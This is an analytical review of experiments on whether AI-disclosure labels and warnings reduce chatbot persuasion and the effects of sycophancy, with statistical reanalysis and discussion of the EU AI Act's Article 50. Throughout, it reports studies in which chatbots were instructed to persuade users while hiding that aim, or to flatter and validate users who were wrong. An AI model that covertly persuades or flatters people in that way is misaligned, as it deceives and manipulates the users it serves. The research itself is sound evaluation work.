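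For this to work, the analysis has to treat the wordings as a sample from a larger set, as it already treats the participants. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that researchers don't need to have drawn the wordings strictly at random, as long as they could have chosen others. How they choose still matters, because a representative sample of texts includes other features that accompany the one under study, while results from a carefully matched set may not apply to other texts, as *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) describes. For example, real warnings that mention manipulation may also be longer, but if a team trims all the warnings to one length, they are no longer typical.

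Teams can vary the model in the same way. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned people to chatbots from four companies, which separates differences between models from differences between samples. Four models are too few to estimate well how much effects vary across models.

One reasonable standard for the broad claim is that the 90% prediction interval must end below 5 points, so that a new warning in a new setting would probably also have a benefit below 5 points. The table shows roughly how many varied trials are needed for an 80% chance of meeting this standard, if the average benefit is zero and each trial has 200 people per arm and a standard error of 1.85 points.

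| True spread between settings | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 |
| 1.7 points | 8 |
| 2 points | 12 |
| 2.5 points | 40 |
| 3 points | Thousands |

These figures are optimistic. If the average benefit were 1 point, a spread of 2 points would require about 50 trials instead of 12. The trials must also differ in the ways the claim covers, because a dozen trials of one sentence on one chatbot don't show how other sentences would perform. Explaining the variation by wording, model, topic and population would take about 40 trials under the rule of ten per characteristic.

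There is little evidence on which row applies to warnings. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) found that the persuasive effect of AI-written messages varied between political issues with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. If a warning removed half of the messages' effect on each issue, its benefit would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points across issues. Differences in wording, model and audience would add to that variation. Results may also become outdated quickly, since Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expect people's skill with AI to change noticeably within six months.

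Wording probably matters most, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's fuller disclosure worked while their plain label produced a null result. No number of further null results for plain labels could therefore establish that notices in general do not work. Researchers have to limit the claim to a narrower class, such as labels that disclose only that the user is talking to an AI, and then test a sample of labels from that class.

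## Claims that labelling AI leaves its persuasion unchanged

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI system. Organisations must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to AI output, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to do so, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Two similar bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 did not pass, as Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes.

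Researchers have reported, based on several experiments, that labels like these do not make AI less persuasive. Even if that is right, the labels may still achieve some of their aims, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* also lists informed decisions and well-calibrated trust. But a legislator counting on labels to weaken AI propaganda would need another measure.

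### A label on a written message

The best-known of these claims comes from *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of four policy positions on a 0 to 100 scale, read a message of about 100 words arguing for it, and rated their support again. The positions included that colleges should pay their athletes and that geoengineering is too risky to consider. The researchers chose topics that people rarely discuss, so that opinions would be easy to move. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message, and the researchers corrected the factual errors.

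A random third of the participants read that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", and another third read that it came from a human policy expert. The rest saw no label. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose by 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label.

The most important comparison for disclosure law is between the AI label and no label. After adjusting for topic and earlier support, the difference was 0.11 points (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). Negative numbers mean the label reduced persuasion, so the interval excludes a reduction of more than 1.73 points, or 18.5% of the shift in the unlabelled group. The 90% interval, which equivalence tests use, runs from about −1.4 to 1.7 and excludes a reduction of more than about 15% of that shift.

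That limit is fairly tight, but readers have to calculate it themselves. Neither the article nor the preprint, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), reports an equivalence test or a margin, although the article describes the effects relative to no label as "clearly null". The researchers planned their sample to detect a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels. They set that figure before collecting the data, so it can serve as a margin, though a lenient one because it is almost a third of the shift. The table applies it to three comparisons.

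| Comparison | Difference | 90% interval | p-value against a 3-point reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label and no label | 0.11 | −1.4 to 1.7 | below 0.001 |
| AI label and human label | −1.04 | −2.6 to 0.5 | 0.02 |
| AI label and human label, after exclusions | −1.82 | −3.4 to −0.2 | 0.11 |

The data easily rule out a 3-point reduction in persuasion when the AI label is compared with no label, and they also rule it out against the human label when everyone is in the analysis. They no longer do so in the last row, which compares the AI and human labels after leaving out people who failed a check on whether they accepted the stated author. Gallegos and colleagues describe this difference between the labels as having "borderline to no significance" (p = 0.063). They had predicted that messages with the AI label would persuade less than messages with the human label, and a one-sided test of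 that prediction would give a p-value of about 0.03.

The exclusions are a poor basis for either conclusion because the researchers made them after people had seen the labels, and removed more people from one group than the other. The preprint reports 29 exclusions from the AI-label group and 74 from the human-label group. Those add up to 103, but the sample shrank by only 86. The journal version changes the 74 to 57, which matches the drop in sample size, and lowers the share of people who believed the labels from 94.6% to 92.0%. The estimates are the same in both versions.

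If the three groups were about equal in size, the 57 people removed from the human-label group had moved about 5 points less than those who stayed. They may have found the message less convincing because they suspected an AI had written it, or they may have disliked the message and then looked for a reason to doubt its author. We can't separate these explanations using the data, so the comparison that keeps everyone is more reliable.

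The 92% also seems to include people who had never thought about who wrote the message, which makes it weaker evidence that participants believed the label. According to the preprint, participants passed the check if they believed the label or if they had not questioned the authorship before the survey asked about it, and the number of exclusions matches the percentages.

In the unlabelled group, 31% already thought that an AI had written the message, so the label can have changed beliefs about who wrote it for at most about 64% of people. If the label affected only those people, the 15% limit for everyone becomes about 24% for them.

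The article also reports that labels did not significantly affect people's willingness to share the message, but this is weaker evidence of no effect. Average willingness was 43.9 with the AI label and 45.6 without a label, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −4.9 to 1.6 points.

The label's wording also limits the claim. It called the AI an expert, which Article 50 does not require, and this may have added credibility that a plain "AI-generated" label would not. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge this, and they note that labels may have unusually little effect on messages built on facts and expert quotations. They tested only four messages, so the study provides little evidence about how much the label's effect varies between messages.

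### A label on a live chatbot

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label much closer to the legal requirement in the last week of July 2026, just before the requirement took effect. Their 1,500 British participants each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence, and to hide that goal. One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their conversation partner was a chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the conversation. A third group saw the same card with the chatbot's purpose and instructions added.

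Attitudes moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with the AI label. After adjustment for earlier attitudes, which were slightly lower in the labelled group, the difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The preregistered margin was 3.7 points in either direction, and the equivalence test succeeded (p = 0.002).

This result rules out a reduction of more than about 16% of the shift, which is no more precise than the result for written messages, but it is the stronger null result for other reasons. The researchers fixed the margin and the test in advance, and their simulations gave the test an 89% chance of succeeding if the label had no effect. Afterwards, 97.8% of the labelled group remembered the label, so few people can have missed it. The fuller disclosure also served as a positive control, because it appeared on the same card and cut persuasion to 6.3 points.

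The chatbot could not have adapted to the label, because its server never received the participant's group assignment. A detector flagged 92 of the 1,500 participants as having used AI to write their answers. Excluding them left the estimate at 0.06 and widened the interval only slightly.

The margin is harder to defend. It is 0.15 times the standard deviation in a pilot study, or 29% of the control group's shift. Its size matters little here because the data exclude much smaller effects, but it would have mattered if the interval had ended at 3.5.

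A more serious limit is that the label gave participants almost no new information. When asked whom they had talked to, 98% of the unlabelled group said an AI chatbot, as did 99% of each other group. If a label had made the other 2% of the unlabelled group immune to persuasion, the average shift would have fallen by only about a quarter of a point. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group even remembered a label they had never seen. The study therefore gives good evidence that a reminder does not help people who already know they are talking to an AI, but almost no evidence about people who do not know. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a basic AI disclosure made no significant difference to how people saw a chatbot, perhaps for the same reason.

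The text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page exempts chatbots from labelling when it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are AI. But the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* says providers should interpret this exception narrowly, so many will probably label chatbots that nobody mistakes for a human, and the null result applies directly to those labels.

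The result applies less clearly to other topics and styles of persuasion. The researchers chose issues on which an earlier study had found AI to be especially persuasive, so there was more persuasion for the label to reduce. When they split the 60 issues into more and less persuadable halves, the label's estimated effect was −0.8 points in one and 1.1 in the other. Neither estimate alone is precise enough to pass the 3.7-point test in both directions. They also used only one model and one factual style of argument, and a label might have a different effect when a chatbot persuades through flattery or friendship.

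### Disclosing the purpose as well

Participants in the third group read on their card that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and to hide that goal. The card also named the position it would argue for and quoted its instructions. This disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). Only 79% of the group could recall the disclosure afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used random assignment to estimate the effect among those who could and found a reduction of 8.6 points, though they had not preregistered this analysis.

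Some of the reduction might come from participants who guessed what the researchers hoped to find and held their ratings down. But at least some people seem to have resisted while chatting, since 15.5% of this group wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced", about twice the rate in the other two groups. The group also wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, so leaving early does not explain why their ratings moved less.

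The card disclosed the purpose, the method and the concealment together, so it is unknown which of them produced the effect. All participants also knew that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Disclosing the purpose might have a larger effect on people who have no such hint, and a smaller one where the purpose is already obvious. It would also depend on companies describing their chatbots' instructions honestly.

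The result may not carry over to every disclosure of purpose. In a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered people towards sponsored products, and about 61% chose one. The share was 55.5% when participants saw a "Sponsored" label and learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products. The 5.7-point reduction was not significant, but if the two groups' results were about equally precise, the 90% interval runs from almost no effect to a reduction of more than 11 points. On an ordinary search page with sponsored listings, 22.4% chose a sponsored product, so the disclosure could have removed between none and about 30% of the increase due to the chatbot.

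Telling people about a chatbot's political slant may also make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports this effect, and people who received the stronger message about bias also rated the chatbot as less persuasive (d = −0.31).

### When people believe they are talking to a human

A label gives the most new information to people who would otherwise assume that a person is speaking. Researchers have studied this by presenting the same chatbot as an AI to some participants and as a human to others. The comparison probably overstates the effect a label would have in practice, because people who see no label are often unsure about the source. But it indicates how much persuasion depends on believing that a human is involved.

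In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which argued against it. Some participants read that they were talking to an AI, and others to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the drop did not differ significantly between the two groups.

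The experiment was preregistered, but the article gives no margin or interval for the effect of the description. A rough interval can be estimated from another comparison in the same analysis, also between two groups of similar size, which had a standard error of 1.2 points. With that standard error and a p-value above 0.25, the smallest effect that the data exclude is between 2.0 and 3.4 points, or 26% to 44% of the average change. This limit is much looser than in either labelling study.

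Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. This factor compares a simple model with one that adds six terms, covering the description, the chatbot's style of speech and their interactions, so it does not test the description alone. If all six terms contributed equally, the factor for each would be about 9.

The manipulation was also weak. In written comments, only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. A larger share of that group also dropped out (47.5%, compared with 42.7%), though the result held when the researchers assumed that no one who left had changed their mind.

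*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) later found a large difference, using a similar method with 554 people who held conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19. Participants' confidence in these beliefs fell by 7.1 points when they thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The difference was 5.9 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2), in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted.

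But the analysis excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, nearly a third of everyone who received the human description. If those people had not changed their beliefs, including them would shrink the difference between the groups to about 1.7 points. If they had changed as much as the AI group, the difference would be about 4 points. It would disappear only if they had become about 5 points more confident in the conspiracy theory. The exclusions could therefore account for much of the result, but probably not all of it.

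The effect of labelling an AI seems to depend on what kind of human people would otherwise take it for. In *Artificial Influence?*, 1,690 Americans with a false or unsupported belief talked to ChatGPT, believing that it was ChatGPT, an expert or another survey participant. Their certainty fell significantly more when they thought it was an expert than when they thought it was another participant. When they knew it was ChatGPT, the fall was not significantly larger than with the supposed participant. An AI that poses as a doctor may therefore gain more from the deception than one that poses as a stranger.

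Some reports that people are persuaded equally by messages labelled as AI or human are weaker evidence than they appear. The abstract of *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* states that a misleading article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. This would be true even if describing the article as AI-written had halved its influence. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments in which AI and human communicators were equally able to change attitudes, but an average across experiments is weak evidence about any one setting.

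The good null results all come from settings where people had little to learn from the label or where the label called the AI an expert. It is therefore still unclear whether labelling an AI makes people resist it more when they would otherwise have taken it for a human.

### News articles and images

A label on published text has to work without the clues a conversation can give that the writer is an AI. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, a proposal to pay everyone a regular sum. Half saw a line at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated the article. The sample is the best in this literature because the survey company had recruited people from randomly selected addresses rather than taking online volunteers.

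On a five-point scale, support for the policy was 0.022 points lower with the label (p = 0.62). On a 0 to 100 scale, the 90% interval runs from a reduction of about 2.4 points to an increase of 1.3. The interval is narrow, but the study can't show how far the article moved people, because the researchers measured support only after the article and every group read one. If the article raised support by 2 points, a label that cancelled the whole increase would still be consistent with this interval.

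Wang and colleagues treat the null result as good news because it suggests that governments can label their own AI-written material without making it less persuasive. The same result would disappoint someone who wants labels to protect readers from propaganda. Both interpretations depend on evidence that the article was persuasive in the first place.

Labels on images do change what people believe. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 7,579 Americans, who each saw a social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image. In the first experiment, a label saying the image was AI-generated reduced belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.24). In the second, a label that also warned the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

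Labelling probably affects pictures differently from written arguments because a picture serves as evidence that something happened, and it loses that value once people learn that an AI made it. The truth of a statistic about college sports doesn't depend on who put it in the message. A claim that AI labels leave persuasion unchanged therefore cannot cover deepfakes, which Article 50 also requires organisations to disclose. The effect on belief may be smaller in a real feed, since some participants said they missed the label even with only one post to look at.

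In the same experiments, the plain AI label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. It reduced intended sharing by an estimated 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second. If the smallest worthwhile reduction is 0.15, the first experiment narrowly excludes one, because its 90% interval ends at 0.14. The interval in the second ends at 0.16, so a worthwhile reduction remains possible.

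## Claims that warnings do not protect people from chatbots

A label identifies a chatbot as AI, which most users already know. They are more likely to learn something new from a warning about what the chatbot may do, such as flatter them or present only one side of an issue. Ibrahim and colleagues cite bills on companion chatbots in California and New York as examples of lawmakers considering such warnings. Several experiments report that warnings do little, but two from September 2026 report that a short warning cut persuasion roughly in half.

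### Three banners above a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues studied sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when the user is wrong. Each of their 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own life, such as a time they had excluded someone. They chatted for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

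One group saw no banner above the chat. The second saw a basic banner stating that the chatbot was AI, not human. The third saw a banner warning of sycophancy: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being (the impact banner). Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right, on a seven-point scale, and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

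The researchers preregistered a rule for these two outcomes. The data would support a null claim if the 95% interval excluded a benefit of d = 0.15, and would contradict it if the interval contained only benefits. The table shows the results of this rule for all six comparisons with the group that saw no banner. Positive numbers mean the banner reduced the chatbot's influence.

| Outcome | Banner | Benefit (d) | 95% interval | Result under the rule |
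|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | Basic | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | Depends on rounding |
| Feeling in the right | Sycophancy | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | Inconclusive |
| Feeling in the right | Impact | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| Willingness to repair | Basic | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | Null supported |
| Willingness to repair | Sycophancy | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | Inconclusive |
| Willingness to repair | Impact | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | Null supported |

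Two comparisons pass, three fail, and one has a limit that rounds to 0.15. If the four groups were about equal in size, that limit was about 0.154 before rounding, and the comparison would narrowly fail.

The rule is stricter than a standard equivalence test, which uses a 90% interval. With a 90% interval, the basic banner passes on both outcomes, and the sycophancy banner's interval for repair ends almost exactly at the margin. The two explicit warnings still fail on the measure of feeling in the right, with intervals that end at about 0.17 and 0.18.

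In the abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues write that the explicit warning "does not reliably reduce" the chatbot's influence, which is fair. The title makes the stronger claim that warning labels do not shift that influence, and the results section states that none of the labels reduced it. By the researchers' own rule, the study supports these stronger claims for only two of the six comparisons, only one of which involves an explicit warning.

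The two explicit banners share the same central sentence, so it makes sense to combine their results. The combined benefit is about 0.08 for feeling in the right (95% interval −0.01 to 0.18, p = 0.08) and about 0.02 for repair (95% interval −0.07 to 0.12). This analysis was unplanned and treats the two wordings as interchangeable. It suggests that the warnings did not meaningfully increase people's willingness to make amends, but may have slightly reduced their conviction that they were right.

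### How much harm there was to remove

Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much harm the sycophancy caused. The best available estimate comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), whose procedure and outcomes Ibrahim and colleagues reused. In its live-chat experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26) and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75).

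If the two groups were equal in size, these intervals imply standard deviations of about 1.6 and 1.9 points. The harm is then about 0.63 standard deviations for feeling in the right and 0.26 for repair, so a margin of 0.15 is a much larger share of the harm for repair.

| Outcome | Harm (d) | Margin as a share of the harm | Largest benefit not excluded, sycophancy banner | Largest benefit not excluded, impact banner |
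|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 0.63 | 24% | 30% | 32% |
| Willingness to repair | 0.26 | 59% | 66% | 35% |

The margin is reasonable for feeling in the right, since a warning that removes less than a quarter of the harm leaves most of the problem in place. It is too lenient for repair, because a warning could remove half of the harm and still count as not working. If the true harm to repair were at the lower end of its interval, about 0.12 standard deviations, even a warning that removed all of it would fall short of the margin. Of the three results on repair, only the impact banner's remains fairly informative after this conversion.

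These shares assume that sycophancy was as harmful in the second study as in the first. The comparison also depends on what the non-sycophantic chatbot did in the earlier study. If it sometimes questioned people's behaviour, part of the 1.03 points came from that questioning. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares its sycophantic model with a neutral one because agreeing with users and challenging them may each have their own effects.

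An exploratory analysis in the 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that the sycophantic model was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's perspective. A warning does not supply that perspective, so users who read it and ignored all the flattery would still not have heard the other side. Even a fully effective warning may therefore have an effect well below the full difference between the two chatbots.

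Sycophantic advice does not necessarily do net harm. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice across 30 kinds of decision. The model was measurably sycophantic, but on average its advice moved people away from their initial leanings, because the information in it outweighed the flattery. More sycophancy weakened this effect. In such a setting, a trial comparing only warned and unwarned users might find no benefit from the warning because there was little harm to prevent.

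### Did perceptions change more than influence?

Ibrahim and colleagues describe a gap between how people see a sycophantic chatbot and how much it influences them. The explicit banners significantly lowered several ratings of the chatbot but did not significantly affect how much people felt they were in the right, or repair. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore warn that such labels could give people a false sense of protection. But a difference in statistical significance is not evidence of a gap, so the table compares the effects directly.

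| Outcome | Sycophancy banner (d) | Impact banner (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |

The effects on perceived objectivity and on feeling in the right differ by only 0.02 or 0.03. The largest gap in the table, between moral trust and feeling in the right under the sycophancy banner, is 0.10. If the two ratings had a within-person correlation of 0.3, the standard error of that gap would be about 0.066 and the p-value about 0.13. For this outcome, the study does not show that perceptions changed more than influence did.

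The evidence of a gap is better for repair. The impact banner lowered moral trust by 0.16 but did not raise willingness to repair at all, and the difference between these effects would have a p-value of about 0.03 if the two ratings were uncorrelated. However, this comparison pairs one of the largest effects on perception with the smallest effect on influence, so chance probably exaggerates the gap.

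Differences in measurement could also create an apparent gap. Moral trust is an average over several questions, while feeling in the right is a single question, so noise probably shrinks the standardised effect on feeling in the right more. The banner told people that the chatbot might validate them when they were wrong, and the survey then asked how objective the chatbot had been. Some people may have repeated the banner without changing how they thought about the conversation.

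The article reports an effect of −0.11 twice, with p-values of 0.049 and 0.011. With groups of about 650 people, both should be roughly 0.05, so the published figures need correcting. The procedure description also mentions "both studies", but the article reports only one. The small p-values for the impact banner's effects on perception should therefore carry little weight, though the estimates are similar to those for the sycophancy banner.

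Ibrahim and colleagues report no check of whether participants noticed or believed the banner, so participants' ratings of the chatbot are the only evidence that they did. Perceived objectivity changed by 0.11 standard deviations, which is small for a banner that directly challenges the chatbot's objectivity. Many participants may have overlooked the banner, doubted it or already known what it told them.

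Such a small change in perception should produce only a small change in influence. In one of the vignette experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy did more to make people feel in the right when they saw the adviser as more objective, with an interaction of 0.72 points. Even if one standard deviation of perceived objectivity accounted for all 0.72 points, lowering it by 0.11 standard deviations would reduce the harm by only 0.08 points, or about 0.05 standard deviations. The estimated benefits of the two explicit banners were slightly larger. The data are therefore compatible with a weak warning having slightly changed both perception and influence.

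Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) provide stronger evidence for a gap between the effects on attitude change and perceived objectivity. They pooled data from 3,982 people across six interventions and report effects of g = −0.04 on attitude change and g = −0.23 on perceived objectivity (g is d with a small-sample correction). The difference of 0.19 is much larger than the corresponding difference in the banner study.

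The range of effects that the figure of −0.04 rules out depends on the study design and on how much the interventions differ. The next table shows the interval in the most favourable case and how it would widen in two others.

| Assumption | 90% interval for the average effect on attitude change |
|---|---|
| Half of the people in control groups, same true effect everywhere | −0.09 to 0.01 |
| Six interventions sharing one control group, all groups equal in size | −0.11 to 0.03 |
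| Six separate trials of equal size, true spread of 0.1, Hartung-Knapp interval | −0.14 to 0.06 |

All three intervals exclude an average reduction of 0.15, but only the first clearly excludes reductions of 0.10 or more. The average is also weak evidence of how well the best of the six interventions works. If the true spread is 0.1, a new intervention of the same kind could plausibly reduce attitude change by more than 0.2.

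Whether 0.15 is a small part of the harm in political conversations is a separate question. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models, so it is a natural source for a margin based on harm. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Marvel and Ju (2026), who found in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions. Warnings therefore appear to do little for a second outcome, but a reported lack of reduction needs a margin and an interval before it can count as evidence that the benefit is negligible.

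*AI Watchdog* (2026), a smaller experiment, seems to show the opposite gap. It tested interventions against manipulative AI tactics on about 150 people in five groups. An alert at the moment of manipulation made people comply less often, but it did not measurably increase how often they flagged the tactic or how aware of it they later said they were.

The experiment does not show that the alert protected people without their noticing. With about 30 people per group, a 90% interval for a difference between two groups extends about 0.42 standard deviations either side of the estimate. The experiment could easily have missed a substantial increase in awareness, so its null result for perception is much weaker than the null results for influence in the banner study. It is more useful as a reason to test alerts during a conversation, since people easily stop noticing a banner that stays on the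 screen.

### What it means to fail to eliminate an effect

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, studied political adverts matched to the reader's personality. In three experiments, with 666, 432 and 669 participants, each person rated adverts under several conditions. People found the targeted adverts more persuasive than the others, even when a pop-up warned them about targeting.

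The title claims only that the warning did not eliminate the advantage, which would be true even if the warning had removed 80% of it. The abstract makes the stronger claim that the pop-up "had no meaningful impact on persuasiveness". The persistence of the advantage supports the title but not this stronger claim, which needs a margin for the smallest effect that would be meaningful and a confidence interval showing that the pop-up's effect was smaller than that.

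The warning could also make people sceptical of every advert that carries it, or it could reduce only the extra persuasion that comes from targeting. These two effects need separate tests. If the warning lowered the ratings of targeted and untargeted adverts by the same amount, people would be harder to persuade, but targeted adverts would still have the same advantage over untargeted ones.

Researchers need a precise study to rule out that a warning reduces the advantage of targeting, because they have to estimate the difference between two differences, the advantage with the warning and the advantage without it. Suppose each person rated one advert in each of the four combinations of targeting and warning, and the ratings correlated at 0.5. The 90% interval for the change in the advantage would then extend about 0.09 standard deviations either side of the estimate in the two larger studies,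 and about 0.11 in the smallest. If targeting gave an advantage of 0.1 and the estimated change were exactly zero, the smallest study still could not rule out that the warning removed all of the advantage. Pooling all three studies would narrow the interval to about 0.055 on each side, which would still not rule out that the warning removed half of it.

Suspicion raised by a pop-up on one advert may also carry over to the next advert without a pop-up, which would make the warning look less effective than it is. Unlike chatbots, adverts cannot answer objections or respond to what the reader tells them, so Carrella and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about warnings in conversations.

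According to *CoMPASS* (2026), Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of an ideally rational user and found that sustained sycophancy could still drive that user into increasingly delusional beliefs. They concluded that warnings about sycophancy were an insufficient safeguard. This shows that a warning may not fully solve the problem even for someone who reasons perfectly, but it could still remove much of the harm.

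The effect of warnings about covert selling is also uncertain. The results of the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* are consistent with a disclosure removing anything up to about 30% of the chatbot's added influence. That range is too wide to conclude that warning shoppers is pointless.

### A warning that reduced political persuasion

Orchinik and Rand report the main evidence that warnings do help protect people in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They had people read a short paragraph before talking with a chatbot, warning that language models can sound confident while being inaccurate or one-sided, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. A control group saw no warning.

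In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined four attitude questions with a choice of which charity should receive $100. In the second experiment, 1,216 Americans each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some saw only the general warning, and others also read which answer the chatbot would argue for.

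| Experiment | Warning | Reduction in persuasion, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing policy | General | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| Fifteen political questions | General | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| Fifteen political questions | General, plus the chatbot's aim | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

The housing experiment alone is good evidence that the warning has an effect (p = 0.001). The researchers preregistered both experiments and state that these are the only studies their team has run on the question, so they did not pick the favourable ones. Only about 1% of participants in the housing experiment dropped out after assignment, which is too few to explain the result. Dropout was higher in the second experiment, at 8% without a warning and 10% to 12% with one.

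Orchinik and Rand's headline estimate is that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). For each combination of warning and topic or style of argument, they divided the warning's effect by the control group's attitude change. They then pooled the resulting 32 estimates with a random-effects model.

These 32 estimates come from only two experiments. Two are from the housing experiment and 30 are from the other, in which two warnings on each of 15 topics shared a control group. The pooling model accounts for the correlation between estimates from the same experiment, which stops the second experiment from counting too heavily. But there are still only two experiments' worth of evidence about how the warning's effect varies between samples, chatbots and designs.

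The researchers also pooled the results in points and found a reduction of 2.06 (95% interval 0.73 to 3.40). The average attitude change without a warning was 8.42 points, so this looks like a reduction of 24%, half the headline figure. Treating 8.42 as exact gives an interval of 9% to 40%.

Part of the discrepancy comes from how the averages weight the two experiments. The pooled reduction of 2.06 points is close to the housing result because that experiment was much more precise. The pooled attitude change of 8.42 points has a very wide interval, from 0.50 to 16.34, which suggests that attitudes moved much further in one experiment than in the other. Averages of about 4 and 12 points would produce such an interval. If attitudes moved 4 points in the housing experiment, the warning removed over 40% of the change there. If they moved 12, it removed about 15%. Dividing one pooled figure by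 the other is therefore only a rough check.

The 48.1% estimate may still be too high, or at least less certain than its interval suggests. An estimate's z-value is its distance from zero in standard errors. The three preregistered comparisons had z-values of 3.3, 1.9 and 2.0, and even an ideal combination of two experiments with results like these would reach only about 4. The analysis in points gave 3.0, but the analysis in percentages gave 8.3, even though dividing by a second uncertain number should not make the evidence for an effect twice as strong.

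The likely cause is that pooling gives more weight to topics where chance exaggerates the percentage reduction. Suppose the true attitude change on every topic is 10 points without a warning and 7.5 with one, a reduction of 25%, and each average has a standard error of 3 points. On one topic, the control group happens to move 13 points, while the warned group moves the expected 7.5. The reduction then appears to be 42%, with a standard error of 27 percentage points. On another topic, the control group moves only 7 points and the warned group again moves 7.5. The warning then appears to increase persuasion by 7%, with a standard error of 63 percentage points. The first topic gets more than five times the weight of the second, so the pooled estimate is about 35%, well above the true 25%.

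This problem is worst when groups are small. Spreading 1,216 people over 15 topics and three groups leaves about 27 people per group on each topic. The small groups also limit what the researchers' test for differences between the 32 estimates can show. The test gave Q = 17.7, when identical true effects would give about 31 on average, so the estimates agreed more closely than chance alone would usually allow. This does not prove that the warning works equally well on every topic.

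The share may also be larger than 24%, because the 8.42-point change in the control group is not a clean measure of persuasion, as Orchinik and Rand acknowledge. The chatbot usually argued against the participant's initial view, and people who start near one end of a scale tend to give a less extreme answer the second time even when nothing has persuaded them. If 2 of the 8.42 points came from this drift, a reduction of 2.06 points would be about 32% of the real persuasion.

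The warning probably reduced persuasion by between a tenth and a half. That refutes the claim that warnings about chatbots never work, but a regulator should not plan on a reduction of one half.

### Why the results differ

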